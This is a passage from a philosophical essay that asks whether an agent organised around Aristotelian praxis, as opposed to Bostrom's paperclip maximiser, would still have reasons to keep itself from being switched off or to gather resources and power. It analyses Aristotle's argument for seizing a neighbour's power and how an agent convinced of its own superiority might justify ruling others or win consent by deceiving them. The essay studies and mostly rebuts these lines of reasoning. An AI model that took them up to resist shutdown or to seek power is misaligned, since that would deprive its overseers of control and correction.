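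Suppose the neighbour is rich and will soon lose the thirty coins at dice. Paying him does little good to anyone, but the woman still owes him the money. Müller seems right that her reason for paying is the loan, which lies in the past. She still wants a result, that he has back what he lent, but it is worth wanting only because he lent it. Whiting could accept this, since a result can be part of a just act without being valuable apart from the act's justice. Müller and Whiting would then disagree about whether the result or the loan comes first in explaining why the woman should pay.

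Müller also explains how acting well can be the end of everything a person does without being a purpose she pursues. He compares this to a card game that people play for fun. A player who must follow suit plays the ace of spades because it is his only spade, and he should play it even if another card would amuse everyone more. Likewise, acting well is the standard by which all voluntary action succeeds or fails, but people needn't plan to bring it about. Müller asks how anyone could reason from a conception of the virtuous life to baking bread or sharpening a pencil.

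If Müller is right, the woman need not aim to be someone who has acted well. Her goal is to repay her neighbour, and eupraxia determines whether that is a good or bad thing to do in the circumstances. This matters for the conjecture about power, because an agent that did treat its own good conduct as a goal could look for means of securing it.

### Is all action production?

Müller objects that utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that brings about the most happiness, treats all action as production. Christine Korsgaard and Tamar Schapiro describe the same picture of action, and Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, borrows their name for it, "Action as Production". On this view, to do something just is to aim at producing some state of the world, and two acts can't differ unless they aim at different outcomes. The woman who repays her debt is then aiming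 for her neighbour to have thirty more coins. A benefactor who leaves thirty coins on the neighbour's doorstep would be doing the same thing, although he owes him nothing.

Consequentialists, who hold that the goodness of outcomes explains which acts are right, can reply that an outcome may include the act itself. Douglas Portmore argues that whenever we act intentionally we aim to make the world go a certain way, but that we may aim only to bring it about that we do the act. Someone can run merely to bring it about that she runs. Similarly, the woman can aim to bring it about that she repays what she owes, which the benefactor does not aim at. Portmore can therefore distinguish their acts and still describe both as producing an outcome.

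This reply succeeds by stretching the word "produce". For Aristotle, making has an end other than itself, so a production whose only product is the act is what he calls praxis. Muñoz also objects that the reply undermines the appeal of consequentialism. He argues that people find it compelling that we may always bring about the best outcome because they think of acts only as ways of bringing about outcomes. But some consequentialists now say that killing one person to save five is worse than letting the five die, because of something bad in the killing itself. They thereby distinguish acts by more than their effects and give up the view of acts that made their theory compelling. Muñoz doesn't claim that this view is false, but he offers an alternative, on which an act can be a response to the situation, as keeping a promise is a response to having made it. This is close to Müller's account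 of justice.

A utilitarian can also reply without a theory of action. She can say that her theory explains what makes acts right, and doesn't describe what people are doing or thinking when they act. She can agree that a decent debtor thinks only of the loan, since people who think that way probably do more good than people who calculate. Müller's charge doesn't seem to apply to this version of the theory. But if the theory judges each act by its own outcome, it still implies that the woman ought to withhold the coins from her gambling neighbour whenever they would do more good elsewhere. Müller would presumably deny this, because the neighbour's right to the money doesn't depend on what he will do with it.

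### A payment that goes astray

Suppose the woman pays her last instalment, ten coins, through a bank. She has the money in her account and gives the right details, but the bank mistakenly pays a stranger. She has not repaid the debt, because the neighbour is still owed ten coins, but that does not settle whether she has acted well.

In Book V, Aristotle distinguishes misfortunes, where the agent could not reasonably have expected the harm, from mistakes, where the agent could have expected it but meant no harm. The bank's error is a misfortune for the woman. If she had copied the account number wrongly, that would have been a mistake, and Aristotle says in Book III that lawgivers punish even ignorance when it comes from carelessness. So we have no reason to blame her for how she sent the money.

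The later Stoics would probably have said that the woman lacked nothing. They compared the good person to an archer whose end is to do all he can to shoot straight, whether or not he hits the target. In Book X, chapter 8, Aristotle mentions a dispute over whether choice or deeds matter more to virtue, but says that complete virtue clearly involves both. By that standard, the woman chose well, but her deed is still incomplete. We can also say that she did one just thing, sending the money, and has not yet managed another, repaying it.

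When she finds out, she has to go on. She should tell the neighbour what happened and ask the bank to correct its error. If the bank is slow and she can afford it, she should pay him again and wait for the refund herself, because he lent the money to her and had no part in choosing her bank. If she can't afford it, she should ask him for more time.

Choosing the repayment for its own sake gives her a reason to check whether the money arrived, and to try again if it did not. If she thought that she had acted well by sending the money and that the rest was the bank's business, we would doubt that she had ever chosen to repay him. She would have chosen only to be free of blame.

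It doesn't give her a reason to keep checking for ever, as Bostrom's AI might if its goal were to make exactly 32 paperclips. She can ask the neighbour once and believe him. A debtor who rang every morning to be slightly more certain would be no more just than one who asked once, and would annoy the neighbour. Judging how much checking is enough is part of acting well towards him.

### Caring about a result without being governed by it

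An agent organised as praxis would therefore make plans and predictions, and would care how things turned out. The generous woman has to work out whether the roof will hold, just as a shipbuilder has to work out whether a joint will. She also wants her work to result in a house, which is a product goal. So the premise that an agent organised as praxis has no product goals is false as it stands.

A weaker premise may still be true. Let us say that a result governs an agent if the agent judges every means only by how well it serves that result. The number of paperclips governs the paperclip agent, which objects to a way of getting steel only when another way is more efficient. The woman cares whether her neighbour gets his coins, but this result doesn't govern her, because she would refuse to use some ways of getting them to him.

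Aristotle says in Book II that the names of some acts, such as theft, adultery and murder, already imply that the acts are bad. There is no right time or way to do them. Stealing thirty coins to repay thirty coins would get the neighbour his money, but it would not be acting well.

Aristotle thinks that results sometimes justify unwelcome means. In Book III he discusses sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm, which nobody would do for its own sake but any sensible person would do to save the ship. He adds that people sometimes win praise for enduring something shameful in return for great and fine results, but that a person should die rather than commit certain acts, such as killing his mother. For Aristotle's good person, then, no result justifies every effective way of getting it.

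According to Hlobil, Müller thinks that when a person deliberates, their main goal usually comes with several limiting goals, which rule out unacceptable ways of reaching it. Müller adds that nobody can list all the limiting goals in advance.

A paperclip agent might also have a filter, in the form of a list of forbidden means, but it would still want as many paperclips as the list allows, so it would have a reason to look for means the list omits. The woman's reason for not stealing is closely related to her reason for paying, since both concern what belongs to whom. If she found a way to take her sister's coins that no rule mentioned, taking them would still be unjust, and finding that way would get her nothing she wanted.

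This protection comes from justice and is weaker for virtues that Müller calls purpose-oriented. A benevolent person wants people in need to have houses, and that wish alone doesn't rule out taking the land from someone else. She has to rely on phronesis, or practical wisdom, to see that helping one person this way would wrong another. Her work also doesn't obviously end with the first house, because other people need houses too.

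## Does an activity with no finishing point ever give a reason to stop?

A benevolent woman who has built a house for one family could go on to build others, since other families will need them. A pianist who plays for pleasure could also go on playing, though her playing leaves no product. Whether a goal has a limit is therefore a separate question from whether it has a product.

| | Bounded | Open-ended |
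|---|---|---|
| **Product** | Build one house | Build as many houses as possible |
| **Activity** | Play this sonata now | Live well for as long as possible |

A builder who wants one house needs timber and tools only until the house is finished. A pianist who wants to play a sonata now needs a piano and half an hour without interruptions, and her goal gives her no use for either after the last chord. An agent that wants to live well for as long as possible makes nothing, but anything that shortens its life counts against its goal. Like an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, it therefore has a reason to keep others from switching it off and to gather whatever it needs to keep going.

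The conjecture that an agent organised as praxis would have no instrumental incentives assumes that only product goals create them. The goal of living well for as long as possible is a counterexample, because it creates such incentives without aiming at a product. The conjecture can survive only if an agent can live by praxis without having that goal. Living well has no finishing point, but an activity can lack one without being better the longer it lasts. Few people, for example, would want a conversation with friends that never ended. Whether praxis is like this too depends on whether more time adds anything to a life that is already going well.

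### Beds and deeds

The conjecture assumes that unlimited wants come from making. In *The Human Condition*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt finds limits in making but not in action. A carpenter making a bed starts from an image of it, and his work is over when the bed exists and can last without him. If he makes a second one, the reason comes from outside the work, because he has to earn a living or there is demand for more beds. Arendt does see how making could go on for ever, since the image outlasts every bed he makes from it, but nothing in making a bed requires him to use the image again.

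This seems right, and it applies to paperclips as well. The paperclip agent's goal is unlimited because it wants as many paperclips as possible, and it could want as much as possible of something that isn't a product.

For Arendt, action is what people do and say among others who can also act. It may have a definite beginning, but it never has a predictable end. A deed affects people who respond with deeds of their own, and she thinks even the smallest act in the most limited circumstances can start such a chain. Nobody can undo a deed, whereas a carpenter can destroy a bed he has made. She concludes that action has no end, because the process a single deed starts can last as long as humanity does.

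Arendt's concept of action is only partly Aristotle's praxis. She takes from him the idea that the whole point of some activities is in performing them, and she cites the passage in the *Metaphysics* where someone who is living well has at the same time lived well. But she thinks people can judge action only by its greatness, whereas they judge everyday behaviour by moral standards. For Aristotle, repaying thirty coins on the right day and for the right reason is as much praxis as anything Achilles did. The idea that action is unpredictable is also mostly Arendt's own addition, since she says that ancient philosophy largely missed it.

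Arendt also complains that Aristotle himself slips into treating action as making. In Book IX of the *Ethics*, he says that benefactors love the people they have helped more than those people love them, because the people helped are their handiwork and they love them as poets love their poems. Arendt thinks that regarding another person this way spoils the relationship the good deed should have created. The complaint seems a little unfair, because Aristotle is explaining an affection and doesn't claim that benefactors act in order to have a handiwork. He adds in the same chapter that the benefactor delights in his own action because it was fine.

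Even if Arendt is right about consequences, it doesn't follow that people who act want anything without limit. Suppose the neighbour spends his thirty coins on a boat, his son drowns in it, and the family's feud with the boatbuilder lasts for generations. The woman's repayment has had boundless consequences, but her goal was to repay thirty coins, and she reached it. The consequences would change what she wants only if she thought she was answerable for all of them. She would then never be finished with what she had done, and would always have a reason to stay alive and keep control over her neighbour's family.

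Both writers set limits to this. Aristotle says that a person's happiness includes parents, children, wife, friends and fellow citizens, but that it has to stop somewhere, because adding ancestors, descendants and friends of friends would lead to an infinite series. He doesn't say where. For Arendt, one remedy is forgiveness, which releases people from actions whose results they didn't foresee. Another is promising, which makes a small part of the future reliable. She thinks people can't forgive themselves, so if she is right, they need other people's help to be finished with what they have done.

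### Closing the shutters

A woman looking at the harbour already has everything that looking is for, so one could argue that another hour would add nothing. If so, she would have no reason to object to someone closing the shutters.

The argument fails because the completeness of an activity doesn't show that more of it would be worth nothing. If a builder has to stop halfway, the work he has already done may be wasted. Closing the shutters doesn't spoil the looking that a woman at a window has already done. So completeness does remove one common reason to avoid being stopped, which is to protect earlier work. But a second hour at the window would be as complete as the first, and might be just as good.

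Aristotle makes two remarks that seem to favour the argument. In Book I, chapter 6, he objects to Plato's followers that their eternal Form of the good would be no more good for being eternal, since a white thing that lasts a long time is no whiter than one that perishes in a day. That seems true, but a man who wants a white wall still has a reason to buy paint that lasts. In the next chapter Aristotle says that happiness lacks nothing, and that we shouldn't count it as one good among others, because adding even the smallest good would then improve it. There he is denying that happiness needs anything added to it, not discussing whether ten years of happiness are better than one.

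Epicurus, who taught in Athens a generation after Aristotle and held that pleasure is the good, gave a more direct answer. He wrote in *Principal Doctrines* 19 that infinite and finite time contain equal pleasure, if we measure the limits of pleasure by reason. He had set the limit for bodily pleasure in Doctrine 18, where he wrote that it stops increasing once the pain of lacking something has gone, and that anything further only varies it. Eating gives a hungry man more pleasure until his hunger has gone, after which a better dessert gives him a different pleasure but not a greater one.

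The obvious objection is that a limit on how much pleasure someone can feel at one time doesn't limit the total, just as two full glasses hold more water than one. *Epicurus on Pleasure and the Complete Life* defends the doctrine by appeal to the Epicurean idea of complete living, which the article calls obscure. The twentieth doctrine gives some idea of what this means. The body behaves as though pleasure had no limit and would need unlimited time to supply it, but a mind that understands the limit achieves a complete life and no longer needs unlimited time. Perhaps, then, Epicurus denies that pleasure adds up over a life. On this reading, a person either lives without pain and fear or doesn't, and someone who does already has a complete life.

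This is close to what the conjecture requires, because an Epicurean who had reached this state would not need to prevent his death. He would also have no reason to bring it about. Under the same doctrine, the mind does not shun pleasure, so he would presumably go on enjoying his garden until something stopped him.

But the view fits pleasure, as Epicurus understands it, much better than it fits praxis. The woman repaying her neighbour in instalments may be free from pain and fear, but her death would still leave the debt unpaid. Aristotle's own remarks about death also conflict with Epicurus.

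### One swallow

In Book I, chapter 7 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle defines the human good as activity of the soul in accordance with virtue. He adds that this activity must take place "in a complete life", because one day or a short time doesn't make a person happy, just as one swallow doesn't make a summer.

This is hard to reconcile with the *Metaphysics*, which lists being happy alongside seeing. If a person who is living well has already lived well, we might expect one good day to be enough for happiness. Perhaps acting well is complete on any day, while "happy" describes how a person's whole life is going. The two texts may also differ, since Burnyeat thinks the *Metaphysics* passage came from somewhere else.

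Aristotle gives some reasons for the condition in the chapters that follow. Children can't be happy, because they are too young to do the acts that happiness consists in. Fortune can also ruin a life, as it did for Priam, the king of Troy, who prospered for many years and lost nearly everything in old age. If many great misfortunes destroy a person's happiness, they regain it, if at all, only over a long time and after many splendid successes.

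Aristotle says that happiness takes a complete life, just as one swallow does not make a summer. This requirement sets a minimum length, but it doesn't imply that more years always make a life better. Kieran Setiya (2014) points out in *The Midlife Crisis* that the Greek word translated as "complete" here is the same one translated as "final" when Aristotle calls happiness the final end. So a complete life may be one that achieves the aim of living, which is to live well, and it need not be as long as possible.

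On this reading, time is very valuable until a life is complete, and its value afterwards is unclear. An agent that accepted this view would have a strong reason to avoid being stopped early. That reason might weaken later, but the agent would need to know when its life had become complete, and Aristotle doesn't say how long that takes. Childhood, maturity and old age give the idea of a complete life some content for human beings, but it is hard to see what a complete life would be for an agent that didn't age.

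### Going for a walk

Setiya tries to explain a feeling that often comes in middle age, that one's projects are worthwhile one by one but somehow hollow when taken together. He distinguishes "telic" activities, which aim at an end point, from "atelic" ones, which don't. Walking home is telic, while going for a walk is atelic. People can stop going for walks, spending time with friends or living a decent life, but they can't complete these activities. He suggests that Aristotle may be drawing the same contrast in the *Metaphysics*.

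Setiya argues that people who pursue telic activities are working to bring them to an end. Someone who cares about writing a book works towards having no more of it to write, and then has to find another book. His main example is John Stuart Mill, the philosopher and reformer. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at once, and found that he would not. On Setiya's diagnosis, Mill had made his life depend on a task that success would end. Living for ever wouldn't have helped him, because he would still have had to replace each finished project with another. Setiya's remedy is to care more about atelic activities, for example by writing an essay on Aristotle in order to study him, instead of studying him in order to write the essay.

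Atelic activities have no end point, so success never gives anyone a reason to stop them. In MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, Setiya remarks that nobody could complete the project of hanging out with friends. He claims only that people can always continue such activities, which doesn't imply that they should or that they would always want to. He also says that people doing something atelic are "already there", because they already have what they want from it. This kind of completeness doesn't determine how long they should go on.

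People stop walking because it gets dark, supper is ready, or the child with them is tired. These reasons come from the rest of the walker's life, so someone who considered only the walk would find no reason to turn back. It takes phronesis, or practical wisdom, to see which of these reasons matter. A walker who stayed out until midnight because strolling has no finishing point would be mistaking the lack of an endpoint for a reason to continue.

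Atelic activities consist largely of telic ones. Setiya says that people can't simply spend time with friends, because they have to spend it in some endeavour, and that particular virtuous acts may be telic although living well is not. A woman who lives justly does so by paying debts and keeping promises, each of which she eventually finishes. So a life of praxis contains many reasons to stop doing one thing and begin another, but it doesn't obviously contain a reason to stop altogether.

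In Book IX, chapter 8, Aristotle says that a good man may give up actions to his friend, since causing his friend to act can be finer than acting himself. Suppose two friends could each pay for a chorus at a festival, and the richer one, who has done it before, steps aside so that the other can have his turn. He then does fewer fine things, at least if we count only what he pays for. An agent that wanted to do as many fine things as possible itself would have no reason to step aside, unless doing so counted for more than paying for the chorus.

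### What the brave person loses

In Book III, Aristotle describes courage as mainly concerned with death in battle, because death is the most terrible thing. It is a limit, and people think that nothing is good or bad for the dead. The brave man fears death as a sensible person would but faces it for the sake of the fine. In chapter 9 Aristotle denies that this is pleasant. He says that the more virtuous and happy a man is, the more the thought of death will pain him, because his life is most worth living and he knows that he is losing the greatest goods. He allows that the best soldiers may be men who are less brave but have nothing else to live for, and who will trade their lives for trifling gains.

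Aristotle holds that the best person loses most by dying. If death took nothing away from an activity that is complete at every moment, the best person would lose least. His view fits his discussion of friendship in Book IX, where he says that existence is desirable for everyone and especially for good people, who find it good and pleasant to be aware of their own goodness. An agent that lived well would therefore have a reason to go on living that doesn't depend on any product, and the better it lived, the stronger the reason would be. So the conjecture can't rely on Aristotle here.

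Aristotle thinks that other reasons can outweigh the reason to continue. In Book IX, chapter 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that the good man will die for his friends and his country if necessary, because he would choose a year of fine living over many years of ordinary existence, and one great and fine action over many trivial ones. Aristotle doesn't ask whether one fine year is better than ten fine years, but what he says about the brave man's loss suggests he would choose the ten. So length seems to count for something, but less than fineness.

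The two passages are hard to reconcile, because in Book III the man who dies bravely loses the greatest goods, while in Book IX he assigns the greatest good to himself. If happiness requires a complete life, a man who dies at twenty-five may also give up happiness, which Aristotle says is the goal of everything else people do.

We can ease the difficulty by asking what the soldier would keep if he ran away. The years that pain him to lose are years of living well with his friends in his city. If he ran, he would live as a man who left his friends to die, and he may not have a city to live in. The goods he loses by dying are real, but running away would not save most of them. This explains his choice better than adding up the goods on each side would, although Aristotle doesn't put it this way, and his talk of preferring one great action to many trivial ones does sound a little like such a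 sum.

The explanation works only if staying alive requires doing something shameful. It doesn't cover an agent that could avoid being switched off without wronging anyone and then do many fine things, which is a harder case than the soldier's.

Aristotle also limits the reasons for which a good person will die. He says in Book III that dying to escape poverty, love or anything painful is the mark of a coward. Choosing death to complete one's own story seems a doubtful reason too. Arendt admires Achilles for choosing a short life and a great deed, which meant that nothing he did later could spoil the deed. She says his story shows that people can achieve eudaimonia only by giving up their lives. She rejects the usual translation of eudaimonia, "happiness", and takes it to mean something like the well-being of the distinct identity that a person shows to others. Aristotle's good man accepts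 death because his friends or his country need something he can't otherwise give them. Without that need, he would have no reason to die, even if his death would complete his story well.

### Aristotle leaves Athens

These texts support the claim that an agent that acts for the sake of the fine will give up its life when it judges the sacrifice to be fine. Unlike an agent that wanted only to live as long as possible, it doesn't put survival above everything else.

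But judging it fine to die is different from accepting someone else's decision that one should die. In Book III, chapter 8, Aristotle discusses soldiers who hold their ground because their commanders beat them if they retreat, or because there are trenches behind them. He says they act from fear, and that a person ought to be brave because it is fine, not under compulsion. He ranks citizen soldiers higher, since they stay from a sense of shame and a desire for honour, and he recalls a battle in which the citizens died at their posts after the professional soldiers had fled. Citizen soldiers come closest to true courage, but Aristotle still doesn't count them as having it because, on his account, they lack the brave man's own grasp of why it is fine to stay.

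Aristotle's brave man can still take orders. A general decides which part of the wall each soldier defends, and a good soldier normally sees that it is fine to obey, since an army in which everyone chose his own post would soon lose. Perhaps a good person would similarly see that it is fine to accept some decisions about his own death. But he would accept them because he judged it fine to do so, and he could judge otherwise. A general convinced that the city would fall without him might think it shameful to give up his command, let alone his life. He might also be wrong, because a person who merely thinks he has phronesis can be just as confident as one who does.

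Aristotle faced a decision of this kind himself. Ancient biographers report that he left Athens when his enemies charged him with impiety, saying that he would not let the Athenians wrong philosophy a second time. The first time was their execution of Socrates. In Plato's *Crito*, an old friend offers to help Socrates escape from prison before his execution. Socrates thinks the jury has treated him unjustly, but he stays because he judges that escaping would wrong the laws of his city. If he had judged otherwise, his wish to act well would have been a reason to escape.

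## Does acting well call for wealth and power?

Acting well takes resources as well as time. The woman who repays her neighbour needs thirty silver coins, and a longer life wouldn't help her if she had no way of getting them. Aristotle acknowledges in Book I, chapter 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that happiness needs external goods as well as virtuous activity, because it is impossible, or at least not easy, to do fine acts without equipment. In many actions, he says, we use friends, wealth and political power as instruments.

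### Equipment for fine deeds

In Book X, chapter 8, Aristotle says that generous people need money to give away, just people need it to return what others have done for them, and brave people need power. Temperate people need the opportunity to be intemperate, since nobody can tell whether someone who never sees a banquet would overeat at one. Wishing isn't enough, he says, because wishes are hard to see and even unjust people pretend to have good ones. He adds that greater and finer deeds require more of these things.

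These needs create an incentive to hold resources as a means of acting well. In Book IV Aristotle says that a generous man looks after his property because he wants to help others with it, and that he doesn't give to just anybody, so that he has something left for the right people at the right time. But Aristotle also thinks generous people rarely get rich, because they are better at giving than at keeping.

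The strength of these incentives depends on the virtue. Generosity is relative to a person's means, so someone who gives less may be more generous if he has less to give. But magnificence is the virtue of spending large sums well, for example on a warship or a chorus, and Aristotle says that a poor man can't be magnificent and would be foolish to try. Someone could combine this with Aristotle's preference for one great action over many trivial ones, and decide to get rich first and do fine things afterwards.

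Aristotle doesn't draw that conclusion. In his discussion of misfortune in Book I, he compares the good person to a general who makes the best use of the army he has, and to a shoemaker who makes the best shoes he can from the hides he is given. The comparison shows that people can act well with little, but not that they have no reason to want more. A general who could have had another thousand men by asking for them, and didn't ask, might have been a bad general.

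### How much is enough?

Aristotle thinks a moderate amount of wealth and power is enough. In Book X, chapter 8, he writes that we can do fine acts "without ruling earth and sea", and that private people seem to do decent acts no less than despots, and even more. He cites the Athenian lawgiver Solon, who thought the happiest people had moderate possessions and had done the finest deeds. These observations are sensible, but they concern what most people need to live well, and they leave open whether a good person with a despot's resources could do more.

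In *Politics* VII.1, Aristotle says that some people think a modest amount of virtue is enough but set no limit to their desire for wealth, power and reputation. He replies that external goods have a limit, as any instrument does, and that too much of a useful thing either harms its owner or does him no good. A carpenter might gain something from a second hammer, but nothing from a fortieth. Virtue, Aristotle argues, becomes more useful the more of it a person has.

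Book I of the *Politics* explains why people nevertheless want external goods without limit. Aristotle says that every craft pursues its end without limit, as medicine pursues health, but that the end limits the means. A doctor gives only as much medicine as health requires. People who want unlimited money have mistaken a means for an end. He thinks many of them do so because they care about living but not about living well.

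The argument is right about instruments, but it makes the limit depend on the end. The paperclip agent could agree that steel is only a means and still want an unlimited amount of it. A good person's ends may also require a great deal. Aristotle says that an excess is useless to its *owner*, and the benevolent woman who builds houses for people in need can live in only one of them. The others would be very useful to families without houses. She doesn't want to own those houses, but she does want the timber and land to build them, and other families would still need houses long after she had met her own needs. Any limit on what she gathers would therefore have to come from something other than having enough.

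### The case for taking a neighbour's power

Aristotle sets out the ambitious version of this thought himself, in *Politics* VII.3 (1325a34–b14). In the previous chapter he has criticised cities that organise themselves for conquest, and has remarked that most people demand just rule for themselves but care nothing about justice when they rule others. He then considers a dispute between people who avoid politics and people who think the statesman's life is best, on the grounds that someone who does nothing can't do well. Aristotle agrees that happiness is activity. But someone who accepts this, he says, might conclude that supreme power is the best thing of all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

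1. Acting well is the best thing there is.
2. People should choose the best thing over everything else.
3. Whoever has supreme power can do the greatest number of fine actions.
4. So supreme power is the best thing to have.
5. So anyone who is able to rule should take his neighbour's power and give up none of his own, and fathers, sons and friends should take no account of one another when power is at stake.

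Aristotle accepts the first two premises. The third looks true, because a ruler can make laws, found cities and feed people in a famine. The argument also relies on an unstated premise, that a person who thinks acting well is best should aim to do as many fine actions as possible himself. (Whether it makes sense to add up fine actions is a separate question, which Aristotle doesn't raise here.)

This is a serious problem for the conjecture that an agent organised as praxis would have no reason to seek power. The would-be ruler wants to act finely and may not care about any product for its own sake, but he reasons as the paperclip agent does, with fine actions in place of paperclips. Power helps with nearly any fine action, and other people's power gets in the way. He even has a reason to sacrifice his friends, although Aristotle thinks friendship is among the best things in life.

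### Robbers and plunderers

Aristotle answers that the argument might have some truth if robbers and plunderers could attain the chief good, but that they can't. He says a ruler's actions can't be fine unless the ruler is as superior to other people as a husband is to his wife, a father to his children or a master to his slaves. For equals, the fine and just thing is to share. So a man who seizes power gains an army and a treasury but can't perform the fine actions he wanted them for. On this view, the third premise may be true of power held justly, but it is false of stolen power.

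One possible explanation of why a theft would spoil what the thief does afterwards appeals to motive. Kim (2021), in *When Aristotelian Virtuous Agents Acquire the Fine for Themselves*, argues that for Aristotle an action is fine only if the agent does it for the sake of the fine. Kim's example is a depraved tyrant who builds a city that promotes the common good. Her action isn't fine, because she does it for her own depraved ends. This explanation covers most tyrants, but not the man in Aristotle's argument, who seizes power because he wants to do fine things.

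The explanation of the usurper's case has to appeal to what he is using. A man who steals a purse and gives the money to beggars hasn't been generous, even if he meant well, because the money wasn't his to give. Aristotle says in Book IV of the *Ethics* that a generous person will not take from the wrong sources. In the same way, a usurper who settles a lawsuit wisely has decided something that wasn't his to decide.

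This explanation doesn't cover everything a usurper does. If he jumps into a river to save a child, he uses nothing that he stole, and his action may well be fine. But anyone on the bank could have done it, so it gives nobody a reason to seize power. Famine is a harder case, since a usurper who opens the public granaries surely does better than one who sells the grain abroad. We could say that he is only giving the citizens what was already theirs, as a thief does when he returns a purse. That seems right about the grain, but less so about his skill in organising the carts that deliver it.

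The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, describes one of the better usurpers, Peisistratus, who made himself tyrant of Athens in the sixth century BC. He was mild and forgiving, and he lent money to poor farmers. People later called his reign the age of Cronus, meaning a golden age. But according to the work, he lent the money partly to keep the farmers in the fields, too busy to think about politics. The loans were good for the farmers and also helped him keep the power he had taken. Other usurpers would have similar reasons, because a ruler who has wronged his fellow citizens has more to fear from them than one whose turn in office simply ends.

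### Making up for it later

Aristotle adds that no success, however great, can make up for what the lawbreaker has already lost in departing from virtue. He presents this as following from the point about fine actions, but it is a separate claim and could be true on its own. It implies that even if some of a usurper's later actions are fine, no number of good laws can outweigh the injustice of seizing power.

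Aristotle doesn't explain why ruling well later can't make up for seizing power unjustly. If he only means that the seizure is very bad, a long enough good reign might still outweigh it. A better explanation is that the usurper has lost more than one good action. Acting justly takes a firm character, and a man who will wrong his friends when the prize is big enough doesn't have one. So his later good laws don't come from justice, however many he makes. He might reform, but justice would then first require him to give the power back.

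A related dispute concerns Aristotle's view of ostracism, by which Greek cities could vote to expel a citizen who had broken no law, often for ten years. Wielenberg (2004), in *Egoism and Eudaimonia-Maximization in the Nicomachean Ethics*, reports Richard Kraut's argument in *Aristotle on the Human Good* that Aristotle considered ostracism just if a citizen had far more power than others without being more virtuous. Because the exile loses years of political activity, Kraut inferred that a good person sometimes accepts a less happy life for the sake of others.

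Wielenberg thinks that Aristotle's good person always chooses what he believes is best for his own happiness. He argues that ostracism doesn't conflict with this. The good person may well be worse off than if the city had never voted to exile him. But once it has justly done so, he has to choose between leaving justly and staying unjustly, and leaving may be better for him.

The objection is that a man facing a just ostracism might do better to stay, since decades of political activity could outweigh the injustice of staying. Wielenberg replies that accepting the ostracism is itself a great act, partly because it lets the other citizens do more, and that for Aristotle one great act can be worth more than many small ones. This may be right, but it makes the answer depend on how great the act is, so a man who expected to govern brilliantly for forty years could still conclude that he should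 stay. Aristotle's remark in *Politics* VII.3 supports Wielenberg's conclusion better, because it rules out this kind of weighing.

Kim also holds that good people try to get as much of the fine as possible for themselves. This need not lead to the competition that worries us, because on this view they are maximising virtuous activity, which includes sharing opportunities fairly. Stepping aside can even be finer than acting, as with the two friends and the chorus. Both friends might then insist on stepping aside, and nobody would pay for the chorus. Kim's solution is that they take turns, as Aristotle's citizens do in office. An agent of this kind would want as much of the fine as it could get, but it would not take its neighbour's power.

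That works as long as justice comes first. If the agent treated fair sharing as one fine thing among others, it could give up a little fairness for a great many other fine things, and the argument for seizing power would apply again.

### Without husbands and masters

Aristotle states his answer in terms of hierarchies that modern readers reject, including natural slavery, which he defends in Book I of the *Politics*, and the rule of men over women, whom he thinks naturally inferior. If his answer depended on these hierarchies, it would fail.

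Aristotle's argument against seizing power doesn't seem to need his hierarchies of husband over wife and master over servant. These are his exceptions to the principle that equals should share power, so without them the principle applies to more people. A man who may not rule his neighbours then may not rule his wife or his servants either, and the argument for seizing power gets weaker because it applies in fewer cases.

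But we need some reason to count people as equals. Aristotle's reason is that they are roughly equal in virtue and ability, which is often false, since some people are fairer and wiser than others. A modern reader could say instead that people's claim to a share in power doesn't depend on how virtuous they are. That seems a better basis, and it has the further advantage that even an extraordinarily good person would have no right to take over, because being better than others would give nobody a title to rule them. Aristotle can't say this, because he thinks virtue does give people a claim to rule.

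Most people still accept the authority of parents. A mother doesn't take turns with a two-year-old in deciding when to cross the road. But her authority exists because the child can't yet decide, and it ends as he grows up, so she would be a bad mother if she kept him helpless so that she could keep deciding well for him. An agent that saw everyone else as children could still appeal to her example to justify its authority over them.

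### Lions and hares

Aristotle ends his answer with an exception for someone superior in both virtue and the ability to do the best actions, whom he says we ought to follow and obey. Vander Waerdt, in *Kingship and Philosophy in Aristotle's Best Regime*, connects this with Book III, where Aristotle says that a man of incomparable virtue would be like a god among human beings and that no law could apply to him. Aristotle compares anyone who tried to make laws for such a man to the hares who demanded equality in the assembly, and were asked by the lions where their claws and teeth were.

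An agent that believed itself to be this person might think that the answer to the would-be ruler doesn't apply to it. But Aristotle limits the exception in several ways:

- **Other people's obedience.** He says that other people ought to obey the superior person, and in Book III that they would do so gladly. He doesn't say that the superior person may force them, and in Book V he says that a king whose subjects don't want him becomes a tyrant.
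- **Evidence.** In a later chapter of Book VII he says that the same people should always rule only if they surpassed the others as much as we think gods and heroes surpass human beings, and only if this was beyond dispute and obvious to the ruled. The ruler's own conviction doesn't count.
- **The kind of city.** On Vander Waerdt's reading, only the best city, whose citizens are good people without qualification, has to accept such a man as king. Every other city may justly ostracise him if it does so for the common good.

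So an agent that believed itself superior and followed Aristotle would wait for others to ask it to rule. In any city that has ever existed, it would have to leave if they decided to send it away.

This is a real restraint, but it has weaknesses. Aristotle says in Book III that people of outstanding virtue suffer injustice if others treat them as equals. An agent that believed itself to be such a person would therefore think that every ordinary rule wronged it, even while it obeyed. The requirement of evidence is also easier to meet dishonestly than it sounds. In the *Constitution of the Athenians*, Peisistratus returns to power by a trick after his enemies have driven him out. His ally dressed a tall, handsome woman as Athena and put her beside Peisistratus in a chariot, and the people of the city worshipped her and let him in.

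The requirement of both virtue and ability matters here too, because a very capable agent of the kind Bostrom describes might be right about its ability but wrong about its virtue, and its ability would help it persuade people of both. Aristotle remarks in Book III that most people are bad judges in their own case. He also reports an argument in Book I that power seems to imply virtue, because superior power exists only where there is some superior excellence. An agent that reasoned this way could take its success in gaining power as proof that it deserved that power.

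Vander Waerdt explains why the citizens of the best city would want such a king. Their happiness lies in philosophy, broadly understood to include enjoying music and poetry, and politics takes up the leisure they need for it. The king doesn't mind ruling, because he has a heroic kind of virtue and finds his happiness in great deeds for the city. Vander Waerdt concedes that Aristotle says little about this virtue, so the account is partly reconstruction. He also notes that the citizens would lose something by not ruling, since Aristotle thinks people acquire practical wisdom partly that way. If Vander Waerdt is right that the arrangement would suit everyone, the citizens would be glad to have a ruler they could no longer replace, and after a generation they might not be able to tell whether he was still good.

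### The chess club

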